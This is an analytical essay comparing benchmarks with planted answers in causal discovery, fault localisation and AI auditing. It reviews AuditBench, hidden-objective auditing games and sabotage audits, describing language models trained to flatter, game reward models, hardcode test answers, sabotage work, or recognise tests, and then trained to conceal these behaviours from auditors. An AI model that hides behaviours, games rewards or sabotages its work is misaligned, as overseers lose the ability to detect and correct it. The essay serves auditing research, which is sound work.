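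Auditors of ordinary language models have to rely on faithfulness, but known circuits could still be used to test which faithfulness metrics to trust. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, ran a similar test on metrics for explanations in words. They edited language models to create pairs of explanations, one known to be faithful and one known to be unfaithful, and checked whether each metric could distinguish them. The metrics' performance varied across tasks and models. Circuit researchers could prune an InterpBench model for a nonsense task like Drori's, or search for a false circuit as small as the true one, and check which faithfulness metrics still score the true circuit higher.

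## Simulated causal graphs and artificial software bugs

Causal discovery methods infer from data which variables cause which others. Fault localisation methods rank lines of code by how likely they are to contain a bug. For years, researchers in these two older fields ranked methods on simulated causal graphs and artificial bugs, where the right answers were known, before checking the rankings against real cases. The checks showed that high scores on the artificial cases could be a poor guide to real performance.

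### Variance that grows along the causal order

A causal discovery method takes a table of measurements, such as the levels of eleven proteins in several hundred samples, and returns a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Researchers rarely know the true graph behind real data, so they mostly test methods on simulations. They generate a random graph, give each arrow a random weight, and compute each variable as the weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise.

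*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that the variances of the variables in such simulations tend to reveal their causal order. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a graph whose arrows never form a loop.) Each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow from causes to effects.

In a chain A→B→C with weights 1 and 2, suppose every noise term has a variance of 1. A is pure noise, so its variance is 1. B is A plus noise, so its variance is 1 + 1 = 2. C is twice B plus noise, and doubling a variable multiplies its variance by four, so C's variance is 4 × 2 + 1 = 9. Sorting the variables by variance therefore recovers the causal order without examining how they are related.

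Varsortability measures how well this works as the fraction of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance, counting ties as half. The chain has three paths (A to B, B to C, and A to C), and variance rises along all of them, so its varsortability is 1. If the noise variances are instead 4, 2 and 1, and the weights are 1 and 0.82, the variances of A, B and C are about 4, 6 and 5. Variance now falls from B to C, so varsortability drops to 2/3. At 0.5, variance gives no information about the causal order, and at 0, sorting by increasing variance exactly reverses it.

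Simulations usually draw positive or negative weights with absolute values between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of these have an absolute value above 1, and any such weight makes the effect's variance larger than the cause's unless another path between them counteracts it. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in Reisach and colleagues' linear simulations.

### A rule that only sorts

To test how useful this pattern is, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately trivial method called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then regresses each one on all those before it, using a form of regression that sets weak coefficients to zero. On simulated graphs of 50 variables, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two leading methods that fit the whole graph at once by continuous optimisation.

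They then standardised the data, dividing each variable by its standard deviation so that every variance became 1. This only changes the units, like switching from metres to yards, but it reduced sortnregress to the level of a random ordering. NOTEARS and the version of GOLEM that assumes equal noise variances had performed excellently before standardisation but did far worse after it. The version of GOLEM that allows unequal variances improved.

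NOTEARS is sensitive to units because it minimises the total squared error. In the example above, A has a variance of 1 and B has a variance of 2. A model with the true arrow, A→B, leaves a variance of 1 unexplained in each variable, for a total error of 2. The reverse arrow leaves 2 unexplained in B and 0.5 in A, for a total of 2.5, so the true direction fits better. If someone records A in units a tenth the size, its variance becomes 100. The errors are then 101 for the true direction and 52 for the false one, so NOTEARS would favour the false one. After standardisation, both directions have an error of 1.5.

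Ignavier Ng, Biwei Huang and Kun Zhang disputed this explanation in 2024. Lohse and Wahl summarise the two objections in *Sortability of Time Series Data* (2024). The first is that methods like NOTEARS sometimes do badly even when varsortability is high. The second is that NOTEARS assumes all variables have equal noise variance, and standardising the data breaks this assumption, so there was no reason to expect it to work afterwards.

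The second objection can't be the whole explanation, because many of the original simulations already had unequal noise, with standard deviations drawn between 0.5 and 2, and NOTEARS did very well on them. But standardising may break the assumption more severely. On either account, NOTEARS scored highly because of information in the scale of the data, which an analyst can't rely on when the units are arbitrary. A method can therefore reach the top of a benchmark by exploiting an artefact of the program that generated the data, even if the method's designers never intended this.

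### Traces that survive standardisation

Many researchers adopted the obvious remedy of standardising the data, although Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald had already shown that this removes only the most visible trace of the simulation. Their test was to decide whether a chain of variables runs from left to right or from right to left. Both directions can produce the same sets of correlations, so a rule that uses only correlations should do no better than chance unless the simulator favours some weights over others.

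In the chain with weights 1 and 2, the correlation is 0.71 between A and B and 0.94 between B and C. Noise makes up a smaller share of each successive variable, so neighbouring variables become more strongly correlated further down the chain. On standardised data, the regression coefficients equal these correlations, so one can guess that the arrows point in the direction in which the coefficients grow. The table shows how often each rule was right when the weights were between 0.5 and 2 in size.

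| Chain and rule | Original data | Standardised data |
|---|---|---|
| 3 variables, sort by variance | 97.5% | 50.1% |
| 3 variables, growing coefficients | 62.6% | 73.0% |
| 10 variables, sort by variance | 99.4% | 50.0% |
| 10 variables, growing coefficients | 93.7% | 97.0% |

*A Scale-Invariant Sorting Criterion to Find a Causal Order in Additive Noise Models* (Reisach, Tami and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a method for whole graphs. The method sorts variables by R², the fraction of a variable's variance that the other variables together can explain. In the same chain, R² is 0.50 for A, 0.90 for B and 0.89 for C, whatever the units, so sorting by R² puts A first but narrowly swaps B and C. On standardised simulations in which R² rose almost perfectly along the causal order, the method beat PC, a classic method based on independence tests, and at least matched FGES, an established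 search method.

### Whether real data share the pattern

If variance also grew from cause to effect in real data, exploiting that pattern would be sensible. Checking whether it does requires real data with a known causal graph, and few such datasets exist. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald used a well-known set of protein measurements with a consensus graph of 17 arrows. Lohse and Wahl adapted varsortability to time series and applied it to extreme flows in rivers, where water carries effects downstream, and to the Causal Chambers, laboratory devices whose causal structure is known.

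| Data | Varsortability |
|---|---|
| Usual linear simulations | above 0.94 on average |
| Proteins | 0.57 |
| Danube | 0.07 |
| Three stretches of the Colorado | 0.29 to 0.43 |
| Causal Chambers (17 datasets) | 0.78 to 1.00 |

The two extremes have plausible physical explanations. Lohse and Wahl suggest that the Danube widens downstream, which dampens the effect of extreme flows. In the chambers, experimenters control the first variables in the chain, and turbulence and other noise build up further along.

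Sorting by increasing variance therefore works on some datasets and fails on others. Lohse and Wahl scored methods by F1, which combines the share of reported arrows that are right with the share of true arrows found. On one chamber dataset, the sorting rule got 0.37, a random order 0.25, and PCMCI+, an established method for time series, 0.08. On the Danube, the sorting rule got 0.08, worse than a random order (0.11) and far worse than PCMCI+ (0.56). A user would need to know in advance whether variance rises or falls from cause to effect, and Lohse and Wahl concede that the physical knowledge required might make causal discovery unnecessary.

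No method did particularly well on the protein data. Reisach and colleagues counted the arrows that each method added, missed or reversed. The average was 11.4 for PC, 14.4 for sorting by R², and 16.2 for a random order, while an empty graph would score 17. These differences are much smaller than in the simulations. However, R² did tend to rise along the causal order in these data (a sortability of 0.82), so the second trace may be partly realistic.

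### How the benchmarks changed

Researchers now often standardise simulated data, and Reisach and colleagues recommend reporting sortability and including the sorting rules as baselines. Some have also built new generators. *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation* (2025) presents one, and cites the opposite extremes in the river and chamber data as a sign that the tendencies in ordinary simulations are unrealistic. Lohse and Wahl had instead concluded from the same results that discarding scale as arbitrary may be premature.

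In *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) doubt that any generator can be neutral. They discuss one that keeps variances level. This confines the weights to a narrower range, in which some real causal links produce correlations close to zero. Methods that rely on detecting those correlations are therefore at a disadvantage. Kugler and colleagues conjecture that researchers can move artifacts around but cannot eliminate them.

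The ranking of methods can also depend on the shape of the simulated graphs. Kugler and colleagues compared DirectLiNGAM, which uses the shape of the noise distribution to work out the direction of every arrow, with FLOP, which leaves some arrows undirected. They assigned random directions to those arrows. FLOP won on the usual random graphs with an average degree of four, where the correlations determine nearly every direction. DirectLiNGAM won on chains of 50 variables, where the correlations determine none. DirectLiNGAM's assumptions about the noise held in both experiments, so only the choice of graphs changed the winner.

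### Ten published comparisons of fault-localisation methods

Researchers in fault localisation could easily get large samples, because a tool can plant thousands of bugs in working programs. Given a program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails, a fault-localisation method ranks the program's statements by suspicion. Spectrum-based methods suspect statements that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. The Ochiai formula, for example, gives a statement the score

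failed(s) / √(total failed × (failed(s) + passed(s))),

where failed(s) and passed(s) are the numbers of failing and passing tests that run the statement. Suppose one test fails and nine pass. A statement that runs in the failing test and one passing test scores 0.71, while one that runs in all ten tests scores 0.32.

Mutation-based methods instead make small changes to each statement, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and rerun the tests. If a change affects the failing tests but few of the passing ones, the statement is suspicious.

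Most earlier comparisons of fault localization methods had used artificial faults, many of them made by similar small changes. Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, rechecked ten published claims that one method was better than another, using 2,995 artificial faults and 310 real ones from open-source Java programs. To keep the comparison fair, they planted the artificial faults in the statements that programmers had changed to fix the real ones, and used the same developer-written tests for both. A method's score was the faulty statement's position in that method's ranking divided by the number of statements, so lower is better.

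| Published claim | On artificial faults | On real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Ochiai beats Tarantula | confirmed | no significant difference |
| Barinel beats Ochiai | reversed | no significant difference |
| Barinel beats Tarantula | confirmed | no significant difference |
| Op2 beats Ochiai | confirmed | reversed |
| Op2 beats Tarantula | confirmed | no significant difference |
| DStar beats Ochiai | confirmed | no significant difference |
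| DStar beats Tarantula | confirmed | no significant difference |
| Metallaxis beats Ochiai | confirmed | reversed |
| MUSE beats Op2 | reversed | reversed |
| MUSE beats Tarantula | reversed | reversed |

All ten differences were statistically significant on artificial faults, and seven were in the direction reported in the literature. None of the ten claims was confirmed on real faults. Of the seven differences that had matched the literature on artificial faults, two reversed and five disappeared.

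The differences were statistically significant partly because the sample was large. DStar did better than Ochiai on 259 artificial faults, tied on 2,736 and never did worse. Such a one-sided result is almost impossible by chance, but the average gain was at most a thousandth of the program's length. By the usual standard for effect sizes, three of the seven confirmed differences were small and the other four were negligible.

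Pearson and colleagues tested whether the differences disappeared only because there were fewer real faults. They averaged the artificial faults that corresponded to each real one, which left 310 data points, and the differences remained significant. They also found no significant relationship between the two rankings among real bugs confined to a single line, which most resemble artificial ones. The ranking based on thousands of planted bugs was statistically significant but did not carry over to real bugs.

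### Why the ranking changed

The mean scores show which methods moved. MUSE and Metallaxis are mutation-based, and the other five are spectrum-based.

| Method | Artificial faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Metallaxis | 0.043 | 0.075 |
| Op2 | 0.050 | 0.048 |
| DStar | 0.051 | 0.040 |
| Ochiai | 0.051 | 0.041 |
| Barinel | 0.056 | 0.042 |
| Tarantula | 0.057 | 0.043 |
| MUSE | 0.078 | 0.206 |

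The rank correlation between the two columns, calculated from the unrounded scores, is only 0.11. Most of the disagreement comes from Metallaxis, which falls from first to sixth, and Op2, which falls from second to fifth. DStar, Ochiai, Barinel and Tarantula are in the same relative order in both columns, and MUSE is last in both.

Mutation-based methods have an unfair advantage on many artificial faults because they can undo the change that created the fault. If the generator turned a + b into a − b, one of the method's own changes turns it back and makes every failing test pass. Almost no real bug can be repaired by a single such change. MUSE ranked the faulty statement higher than Tarantula did on 69% of the artificial faults but only 35% of the real ones. Like NOTEARS, MUSE benefited from how the benchmark cases were made.

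Metallaxis's drop in the ranking also depends on the metric. About 10% of real bugs involve statements that the tool can't change without breaking the program, such as some return statements, and Metallaxis puts these at the end of its list. These few very bad results make its average much worse. When Pearson and colleagues instead ranked the seven methods on each real bug and averaged the ranks, Metallaxis came first. A programmer who can tolerate an occasional useless list might reasonably prefer it.

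Testing on real bugs also changed which design choices seemed important. Most earlier papers had concentrated on the formula, but across 156 combinations of design choices, the formula explained at most 2% of the variation in scores that wasn't due to the bugs themselves. Pearson and colleagues then combined the two families of methods, and their best hybrid put a faulty statement in the top five for 36% of real bugs, compared with 30% for DStar and 29% for Metallaxis. They chose this hybrid from several variants using the same 395 real bugs they scored it on, so some of the gain may be due to selection error.

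*Locating Faults with Program Slicing* (2021) compares statistical formulas with slicing, which traces the statements that could have influenced a wrong result. It reports that the formulas did better on artificial faults, while slicing did better on real ones. The best formula also differed between the two kinds of fault.

### Where the likeness to circuit discovery breaks down

The most important difference is that programmers can confirm a real bug afterwards. When they change the code and the failing test passes, the change shows which statements were at fault. The answer is sometimes ambiguous, because in about 30% of fixes programmers add code instead of changing it. For those fixes, Pearson and colleagues had to list by hand all the places where the missing lines could go, but they still had a usable answer for every bug.

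Circuit researchers have no comparable test for GPT-2, because a circuit can pass an ablation test without reflecting how the model works, as some of Drori's circuits did. They can therefore repeat the first half of Pearson and colleagues' study, which used planted bugs, but not the second half, which used real ones.

Causal discovery also differs from circuit discovery in its central difficulty, which is often to decide which of two correlated variables is the cause. Sorting by variance works because it supplies that order. In a transformer, the order is already known, since edges run only from earlier components to later ones, and researchers can intervene on any component as often as they like. They don't know which edges matter for a given behaviour. To matter, a trace of the generator would therefore have to distinguish circuit edges from the rest or distort some methods' scores. The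 size of activations might do the first, and the very small gradients in InterpBench's models may do the second.

Such traces are probably harder to find in trained networks. Reisach and colleagues could work out why variance grows because a short formula generates the data. Gradient descent produces the weights of a semi-synthetic model, and nobody can derive from a formula what other traces training leaves in them. A simple baseline doesn't require such a derivation. For InterpBench, the counterpart of sortnregress would rank edges by the size of the activations they carry, without any intervention or gradient. If this baseline came close to the best methods, InterpBench would have a problem like the one in causal discovery.

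The artificial bugs were also more realistic than InterpBench's semi-synthetic transformers in one respect. Each bug was a single altered statement in a real program, whereas the transformers are entirely artificial. Even so, the ranking on artificial bugs did not hold for real ones. Planted models are more like the altered programs, since most of each one is an ordinary language model.

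## Auditing tools tested on 56 language models with planted behaviours

Planting behaviours in full-sized language models lets researchers test auditing tools against a known answer. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and measured how often an automated auditor found the behaviour using different tools. They planted the behaviours in several ways, so their results also show how much a tool's usefulness depends on the planting method.

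### Two ways to plant and two ways to conceal

All 56 models started as Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and each plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Some behaviours, such as flattery and self-promotion, show up in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. The "Contextual Optimism" models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else, and the "Anti-AI Regulation" models express scepticism when a conversation turns to specific legislation.

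Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained the transcript models on 6,000 conversations, half demonstrating the behaviour and half ordinary. They trained the document models on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested the models with prompts and forced openings designed to extract a confession of the planted behaviour. The transcript models confessed about 9% of the time and the document models about 51%. These rates would have made the audits too easy, so the researchers added a second round of training. They collected confessions, had another language model rewrite them to remove the admission, and used the results in one of two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate the rewritten answers. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) also penalises the original confessions,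 and it worked better, cutting the confession rates to about 1% for the transcript models and 2% for the document models.

Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting and two ways of concealing make 56 models.

### The automated auditor and its tools

The auditor is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It questions a model with a planted behaviour until it has written 25,000 tokens, then lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A second language model counts the investigation as a success if any of the ten is right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations.

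The simplest set allows only chat. Each of the others adds one tool:

- Four black-box tools need no access to the model's internals. Prefilling writes the first words of the model's answer for it. User sampling makes the model write the user's message instead of its own. Text completion drops the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text. Petri, an existing auditing agent, supplies records of conversations it has already held with the model.
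- Three scaffolded tools automate prefilling, user sampling and text completion. An auxiliary model writes up to 100 varied prompts at a time, and the agent gets all the results.
- Five white-box tools work on activations. Two of them steer the model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, one meant to make it more honest and one to imitate the effect of prefilling. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) break activations down into features with readable labels. The logit lens turns activations from a middle layer into word predictions. Activation oracles are language models that describe another model's activations in words.

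None of these is a circuit-discovery method.

### How the results depend on the recipe

In the first release of the benchmark, the agent succeeded in about 37% of investigations with chat alone. Scaffolded user sampling and scaffolded text completion were the best tools, each with a success rate above 50%. Plain prefilling didn't help, and plain user sampling helped only a little. Activation oracles were the best white-box tool.

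These averages hide large differences between recipes:

| Planting | Concealment | Effect of adding tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | Easiest to audit; most tools help, including white-box ones |
| Documents | KTO | User sampling and text completion help a lot; white-box tools help less |
| Transcripts | SFT | User sampling and text completion help somewhat; white-box tools help less |
| Transcripts | KTO | Hardest to audit; agents with extra tools often do worse than with chat alone |

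The ranking of the tools changes with how the models were trained. Plain chat is one of the weakest options on document models trained with SFT, but one of the stronger ones on transcript models trained with KTO. A developer who had built only document models with SFT would have concluded that nearly every tool is worth having.

The Anti-AI Regulation model from the easiest group shows how large the differences between tools can be:

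| Tool added to chat | Successes in 16 investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 3 |
| Steering that imitates prefilling | 5 |
| Activation oracles | 14 |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 16 |

Sheshadri and colleagues present this model as one where SAEs make detection possible. In the transcripts, the SAE lists features related to AI governance and the agent then asks about policy, which shows how the tool could help. But three successes against none could easily be luck (p = 0.23 by Fisher's exact test). The results for activation oracles and scaffolded user sampling are far beyond chance on this model, but they don't show whether these tools help with other behaviours. No white-box tool helped with Contextual Optimism, for example, while scaffolded user sampling found it in 15 of 16 investigations of a document model and all 16 of a transcript model.

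Extra tools can hurt an audit by distracting the agent. Steering a model towards honesty often produces false admissions of faults, and the agent then spends its time investigating them. Agents given Petri's records find the behaviours Petri found but miss others that they would have discovered through ordinary chat.

The agent can also fail to use good evidence. On a model that cheats at programming by hardcoding the answers to test cases, the SAE picked out features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. It matters for benchmark design because they tuned the tools on a measure that took less compute, which was whether a judge who already knew the behaviour considered the tool's output informative. Such a judge can recognise a clue much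 more easily than an agent that doesn't know the behaviour.

### Twelve models used for tuning

Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which covered six behaviours and both ways of planting them. For example, they tried nine strengths for the steering vectors and eleven cutoffs for filtering the SAE's output. All 12 models had been trained to conceal their behaviours with SFT rather than KTO.

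This leaves two explanations for the tools' poor results on KTO models. Either KTO hides behaviour better, which the lower confession rates support, or the tools' settings suit SFT models. Retuning the tools on a few KTO models would distinguish between these explanations. Tuning can't explain all the poor results, since the white-box tools were also less effective on transcript models, which were in the tuning set.

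The scores also include the models used for tuning. Anti-AI Regulation was one of the six tuning behaviours, so the activation oracles' 14 successes come from a model used to tune the tool. Contextual Optimism wasn't among the six. The selection error is probably modest because there were so few settings to choose from, and readers could estimate it by comparing the published per-model results for the six tuning behaviours with those for the other eight.

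### Why 56 models are not 56 tests

Each behaviour appears in four models. If a tool finds flattery in one, it will probably find it in the other three, because such a model flatters nearly everyone. The agent reliably found flattery, emotional bonding and self-promotion through chat alone. These behaviours account for 12 of the 56 models, or 21% of the total score, but hardly help to distinguish between tools.

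The models are related in other ways too. Concealment training freezes the planted weights and adds a second set on top, so the SFT and KTO versions of a model apparently share the same planted weights. A single pipeline using various versions of Claude generated the training data for all the models. Sheshadri and colleagues also built a version of the suite from the smaller Qwen 3 14B, but they compared the tools only on Llama and warn that the results may differ on other models.

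Running 16 investigations per model makes the success rate on that model more precise, but it doesn't add new behaviours. For a claim about behaviours in general, the sample size is closer to 14 than to 56, and how much closer depends on how much the results agree across models with the same behaviour. Even with 14 behaviours, a count of wins can be hard to interpret without knowing how many of the others were ties. On document models with SFT, activation oracles beat plain chat on eight behaviours. If they lost on the other six, the result would be consistent with chance (p = 0.79 on a sign test), but if the other six were ties, it would be strong evidence that activation oracles do better (p = 0.008).

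The 56 models do provide a good comparison of recipes, because the same 14 behaviours appear under each. This let Sheshadri and colleagues show that the recipe matters. A suite of 56 unrelated behaviours, all planted in the same way, would have been better for ranking the tools but could not have shown the recipe's effect.

### Traces that planting leaves behind

A tool may find a planted behaviour by detecting side effects of the training that planted it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with planted behaviours, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six gave bad advice on subjects such as medicine, six played a game in which they had to hide a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats from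 training on lists of numbers.

The researchers ran each model and its original on 10,000 random web texts unrelated to the planted behaviour. They subtracted the original's activations from the planted model's at each of the first five tokens and averaged the differences over the texts. Then they translated the averages into words. For the cat-loving model, the words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Across groups of models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data. When the researchers added the average difference back into the planted model while it answered unrelated questions, it produced text resembling its training data.

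An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to work out what each model had been trained on. A grade of 2 out of 5 meant it had identified the general subject, and a grade of 4 required specific details.

| Information available to the agent | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

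This tool would easily beat the others on a benchmark of such models, but it found little or nothing when Minder and colleagues applied it to models given ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects. They suspect the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing "baking" whatever the text. When they removed this constant signal, the planted models got worse at predicting their own training documents, as expected, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text.

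This explanation suggests a remedy, which Minder and colleagues tried by mixing web text into the 40,000 training documents. Adding one web text for every ten documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 in any setting. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, most noticeably the 1-billion-parameter Llama, which lost some of the planted belief along with the trace.

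AuditBench plants behaviours by training models on either transcripts or documents. Half of the transcripts were ordinary conversations, but Sheshadri and colleagues mention no ordinary text among the 40,000 documents. The models trained on documents may therefore be easier to audit because their training data was more uniform, and the difference between describing and demonstrating a behaviour may matter less. Training new models on an equal mix of such documents and ordinary text would test this.

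Black-box tools can also exploit traces of training. Scaffolded user sampling found Contextual Optimism because the models, when asked to write a user's message, wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The training conversations were full of such users. A production model is trained on a vast range of conversations, so the few that trigger a rare behaviour would seldom turn up in a sample of 100.

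Some traces are mistakes. After the first release, Sheshadri and colleagues found that some KTO models wrote a fake user reply after finishing their own answer. This happened in about 20% of the transcripts they checked, almost all of them from KTO models. The cause was a bug that had replaced the model's answers with user messages in 11% of the KTO training pairs. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments, and the scaffolded tools still performed best.

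The danger is greatest for tools that learn from planted models, as the graph-based circuit finder learned from InterpBench. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a set of added weights, trained on models with known behaviours, that makes a new model describe what it has learned. On AuditBench it outperformed all the other tools and got at least one correct description from 50 of the 56 models. Its training set contained no models resembling the AuditBench ones, which is good evidence against simple memorisation. But researchers trained the behaviours into both sets of models, so the result can't show how well the tool would detect a behaviour that arose by accident. *WaXup* (2026) reports that a similar tool did quickly memorise the 520 planted models in its training set, and proposes averaging the weights of models to create more varied training examples.

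### One model and four teams

Before AuditBench, the best-known test of this kind used a single model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The objective concerned reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. Marks and colleagues invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, and trained the language model on documents describing all 52. They then rewarded it for exploiting 47 of them. It began exploiting the other five as well, along with new flaws described in a prompt, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. They also trained it to hide this aim.

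The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not. Each successful team found the few training documents that described the flaws, some by using SAEs and some by getting the model to reveal information. Marks and colleagues later found that a simple search of the data by similarity of meaning could have replaced the fastest team's use of SAEs.

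Testing on a single model can show that something is possible, and this game showed that auditors can uncover a hidden objective of this sort. It can also show that a tool is unnecessary, as the similarity search did. But the game can't rank techniques, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because there were only four teams and they differed in size and experience. Even the apparent benefit of access to internals and data is uncertain. If access made no difference and one of the four teams was bound to fail, the team without access would be the one to fail a quarter of the time. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* adds that with so few test models, nobody can tell a general auditing ability from an artefact of how one model was made.

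The study still produced useful ideas. Marks and colleagues introduced user sampling in a follow-up analysis, separate from the game, and also used text completion. Scaffolded versions of both later ranked highest on AuditBench. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), who released an open copy of the model, say that methods from the game also informed later audits of production models.

### From planted models to production models

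*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such tools work on behaviour that researchers did not plant, using Chinese language models. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but occasionally answer correctly, which shows that they have the knowledge. The team asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions and compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts taken from an uncensored model.

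| Tool | On AuditBench | On the censored models |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | Among the best when scaffolded | Among the best |
| User sampling | Among the best when scaffolded | Worse than simply asking |
| Prefilling | No help unless scaffolded | Reveals many more facts |
| Sparse autoencoders | Mixed results | No evidence that they help |

Text completion also worked well on the censored models, and on three much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1. User sampling worked on AuditBench but not on the censored models. One Qwen3 model tended to stop after a few words, and the other usually finished the user's question and then gave another censored answer. User sampling may also have failed partly because the censored models, unlike those in AuditBench, had no narrow set of training conversations for it to reproduce.

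The results for prefilling moved in the other direction, possibly because AuditBench used prefilling to extract confessions and then trained the models not to make them.

This comparison is limited because an AuditBench agent has to discover an unknown behaviour, while Casademunt and colleagues already knew which subjects to ask about. Their ranking also depends on the questions they chose, which drew a mixture of true and false answers. They expect that abliteration, which deletes the internal signal for refusing, would have won on questions the models always refuse. The SAE test was also a small side investigation. Still, a tool that led on the 56 models with planted behaviours made results worse on two ordinary models.

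A newer white-box tool has been tested on both a model with a planted motivation and a production model. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes the tool, which translates a model's activations into sentences. According to a summary of Anthropic's original post, auditors without access to the training data found the planted model's root motivation 12–15% of the time with the tool and less than 3% of the time without it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented the situation as a test without saying so. A success rate can be calculated only for the planted model, because nobody knows how much the tool missed in Opus 4.6.

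### What a real audit asks for

AuditBench's agent starts with the information that every model has a hidden behaviour, and it gets ten guesses with no penalty for wrong ones. An agent that had the public list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and succeed 71% of the time without examining the model, well above the 37% for chat. Future language models may have AuditBench in their training data, so this is a practical concern for anyone who reruns the benchmark with a newer agent.

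In a real audit, the auditor must first establish whether anything is wrong. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included this step in their test of Anthropic's own procedure, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for instance by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless versions. Petri generated about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher who normally works on such audits had two hours to judge the five models.

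The researcher classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% and each harmless model one below 50%. Random guessing would get all five right once in 32 attempts. Working alone, the automated agent flagged only one of the three saboteurs. It had correctly marked individual transcripts from the other two, but averaging scores over thousands of conversations hid this evidence. The researcher found it by reading the worst-scoring transcripts.

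The two harmless models also behaved worse than the released Sonnet 4.5 because of their extra training. A tool that flagged every model that scored worse than the released one would have caught all three saboteurs, but it would also have wrongly flagged both harmless models. On a benchmark with no harmless models, that tool would look perfect. However, the saboteurs did not try to hide, and Treutlein and colleagues claim only that their procedure can catch overt sabotage.

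An auditor also has to decide how serious a finding is and whether to block a release, but AuditBench gives the same credit for discovering flattery as for discovering a secret political loyalty.

### Finding a behaviour and finding a circuit

A successful AuditBench investigation produces a description of the model's behaviour, such as "this model praises the work of Anthropic researchers". The description doesn't include which attention heads detect the researcher or how they affect the answer, and AuditBench couldn't reward a tool for finding this out because the circuits in its models aren't known. Its best tools don't examine the model's internals.

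Circuit discovery has the opposite limitation. As with the refund chatbot, somebody has to suspect the praise before a method can explain it. High scores on InterpBench and on AuditBench are therefore evidence of different abilities, and a method could have one without the other.

The two could work in sequence. Once an agent had found Contextual Optimism, it would be easy to write pairs of prompts for EAP-IG, with the same draft coming from an Anthropic researcher in one and a university researcher in the other. EAP-IG could then rank the edges that carry the difference. Cutting the top-ranked edges should stop the special treatment and leave ordinary feedback unchanged, including on prompts not used in the search. Passing this test would show that a circuit-discovery method had given the auditor useful information about a 70-billion-parameter model, though it wouldn't prove that the circuit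 was the true one.

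## What the cases have in common and where they differ

High scores were misleading in most of the cases so far, but for different reasons. Developers had tuned for the score in only some of them. The table compares the cases, and its last column lists the harm researchers measured, either outside the suite or with a second score.

| Case | What was known | Who could fit what to the suite | Error shown | Measured harm |
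|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC on compiled models | Circuits | Developers could choose the ablation | Construction gap | Lower scores on three language-model tasks |
| InterpBench's five methods | Circuits | Developers could choose settings | Possibly a construction gap | None; harm is only possible |
| MIB leaderboard | Right answers, plus one circuit | Developers could train on the metric itself | Metric gap | Very poor CMD for the leader on CPR |
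| Graph Circuit Learning | Circuits | A neural network could learn from the labels | Selection error | Lower scores on new models of the same kind |
| ERASER and EVAL-X | Models' predictions and true labels, but no true explanations | A cheater could alter the model or hide the answer | Metric gap | Random highlighting beat real methods |
| Drori's pruned circuits | Right answers | Pruning could choose what to ablate | Metric gap | Circuits failed on prompts the full model could handle |
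| Simulated causal graphs | Graphs | Methods could exploit the scale of the data | Construction gap | Sudden failure on standardised data |
| Artificial bugs | Locations of the bugs | Some methods could undo the planted change | Construction gap | Different ranking on 310 real bugs |
| AuditBench | Behaviours | Developers tuned tools on 12 of the 56 models | Construction gap | User sampling failed on two ordinary models |

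### Goodhart effects and unstable rankings

A Goodhart effect requires a person or algorithm to optimise for a score, and the score to rise without a matching improvement in what it is meant to measure. Rankings can also differ between two sets of models when nobody has optimised for either, which makes the benchmark a poor guide for reasons other than tuning.

By this definition, the ERASER wrapper and Drori's pruned circuits are clear Goodhart effects. The leader on CPR is a partial case, because CPR greatly exaggerated a real advantage.

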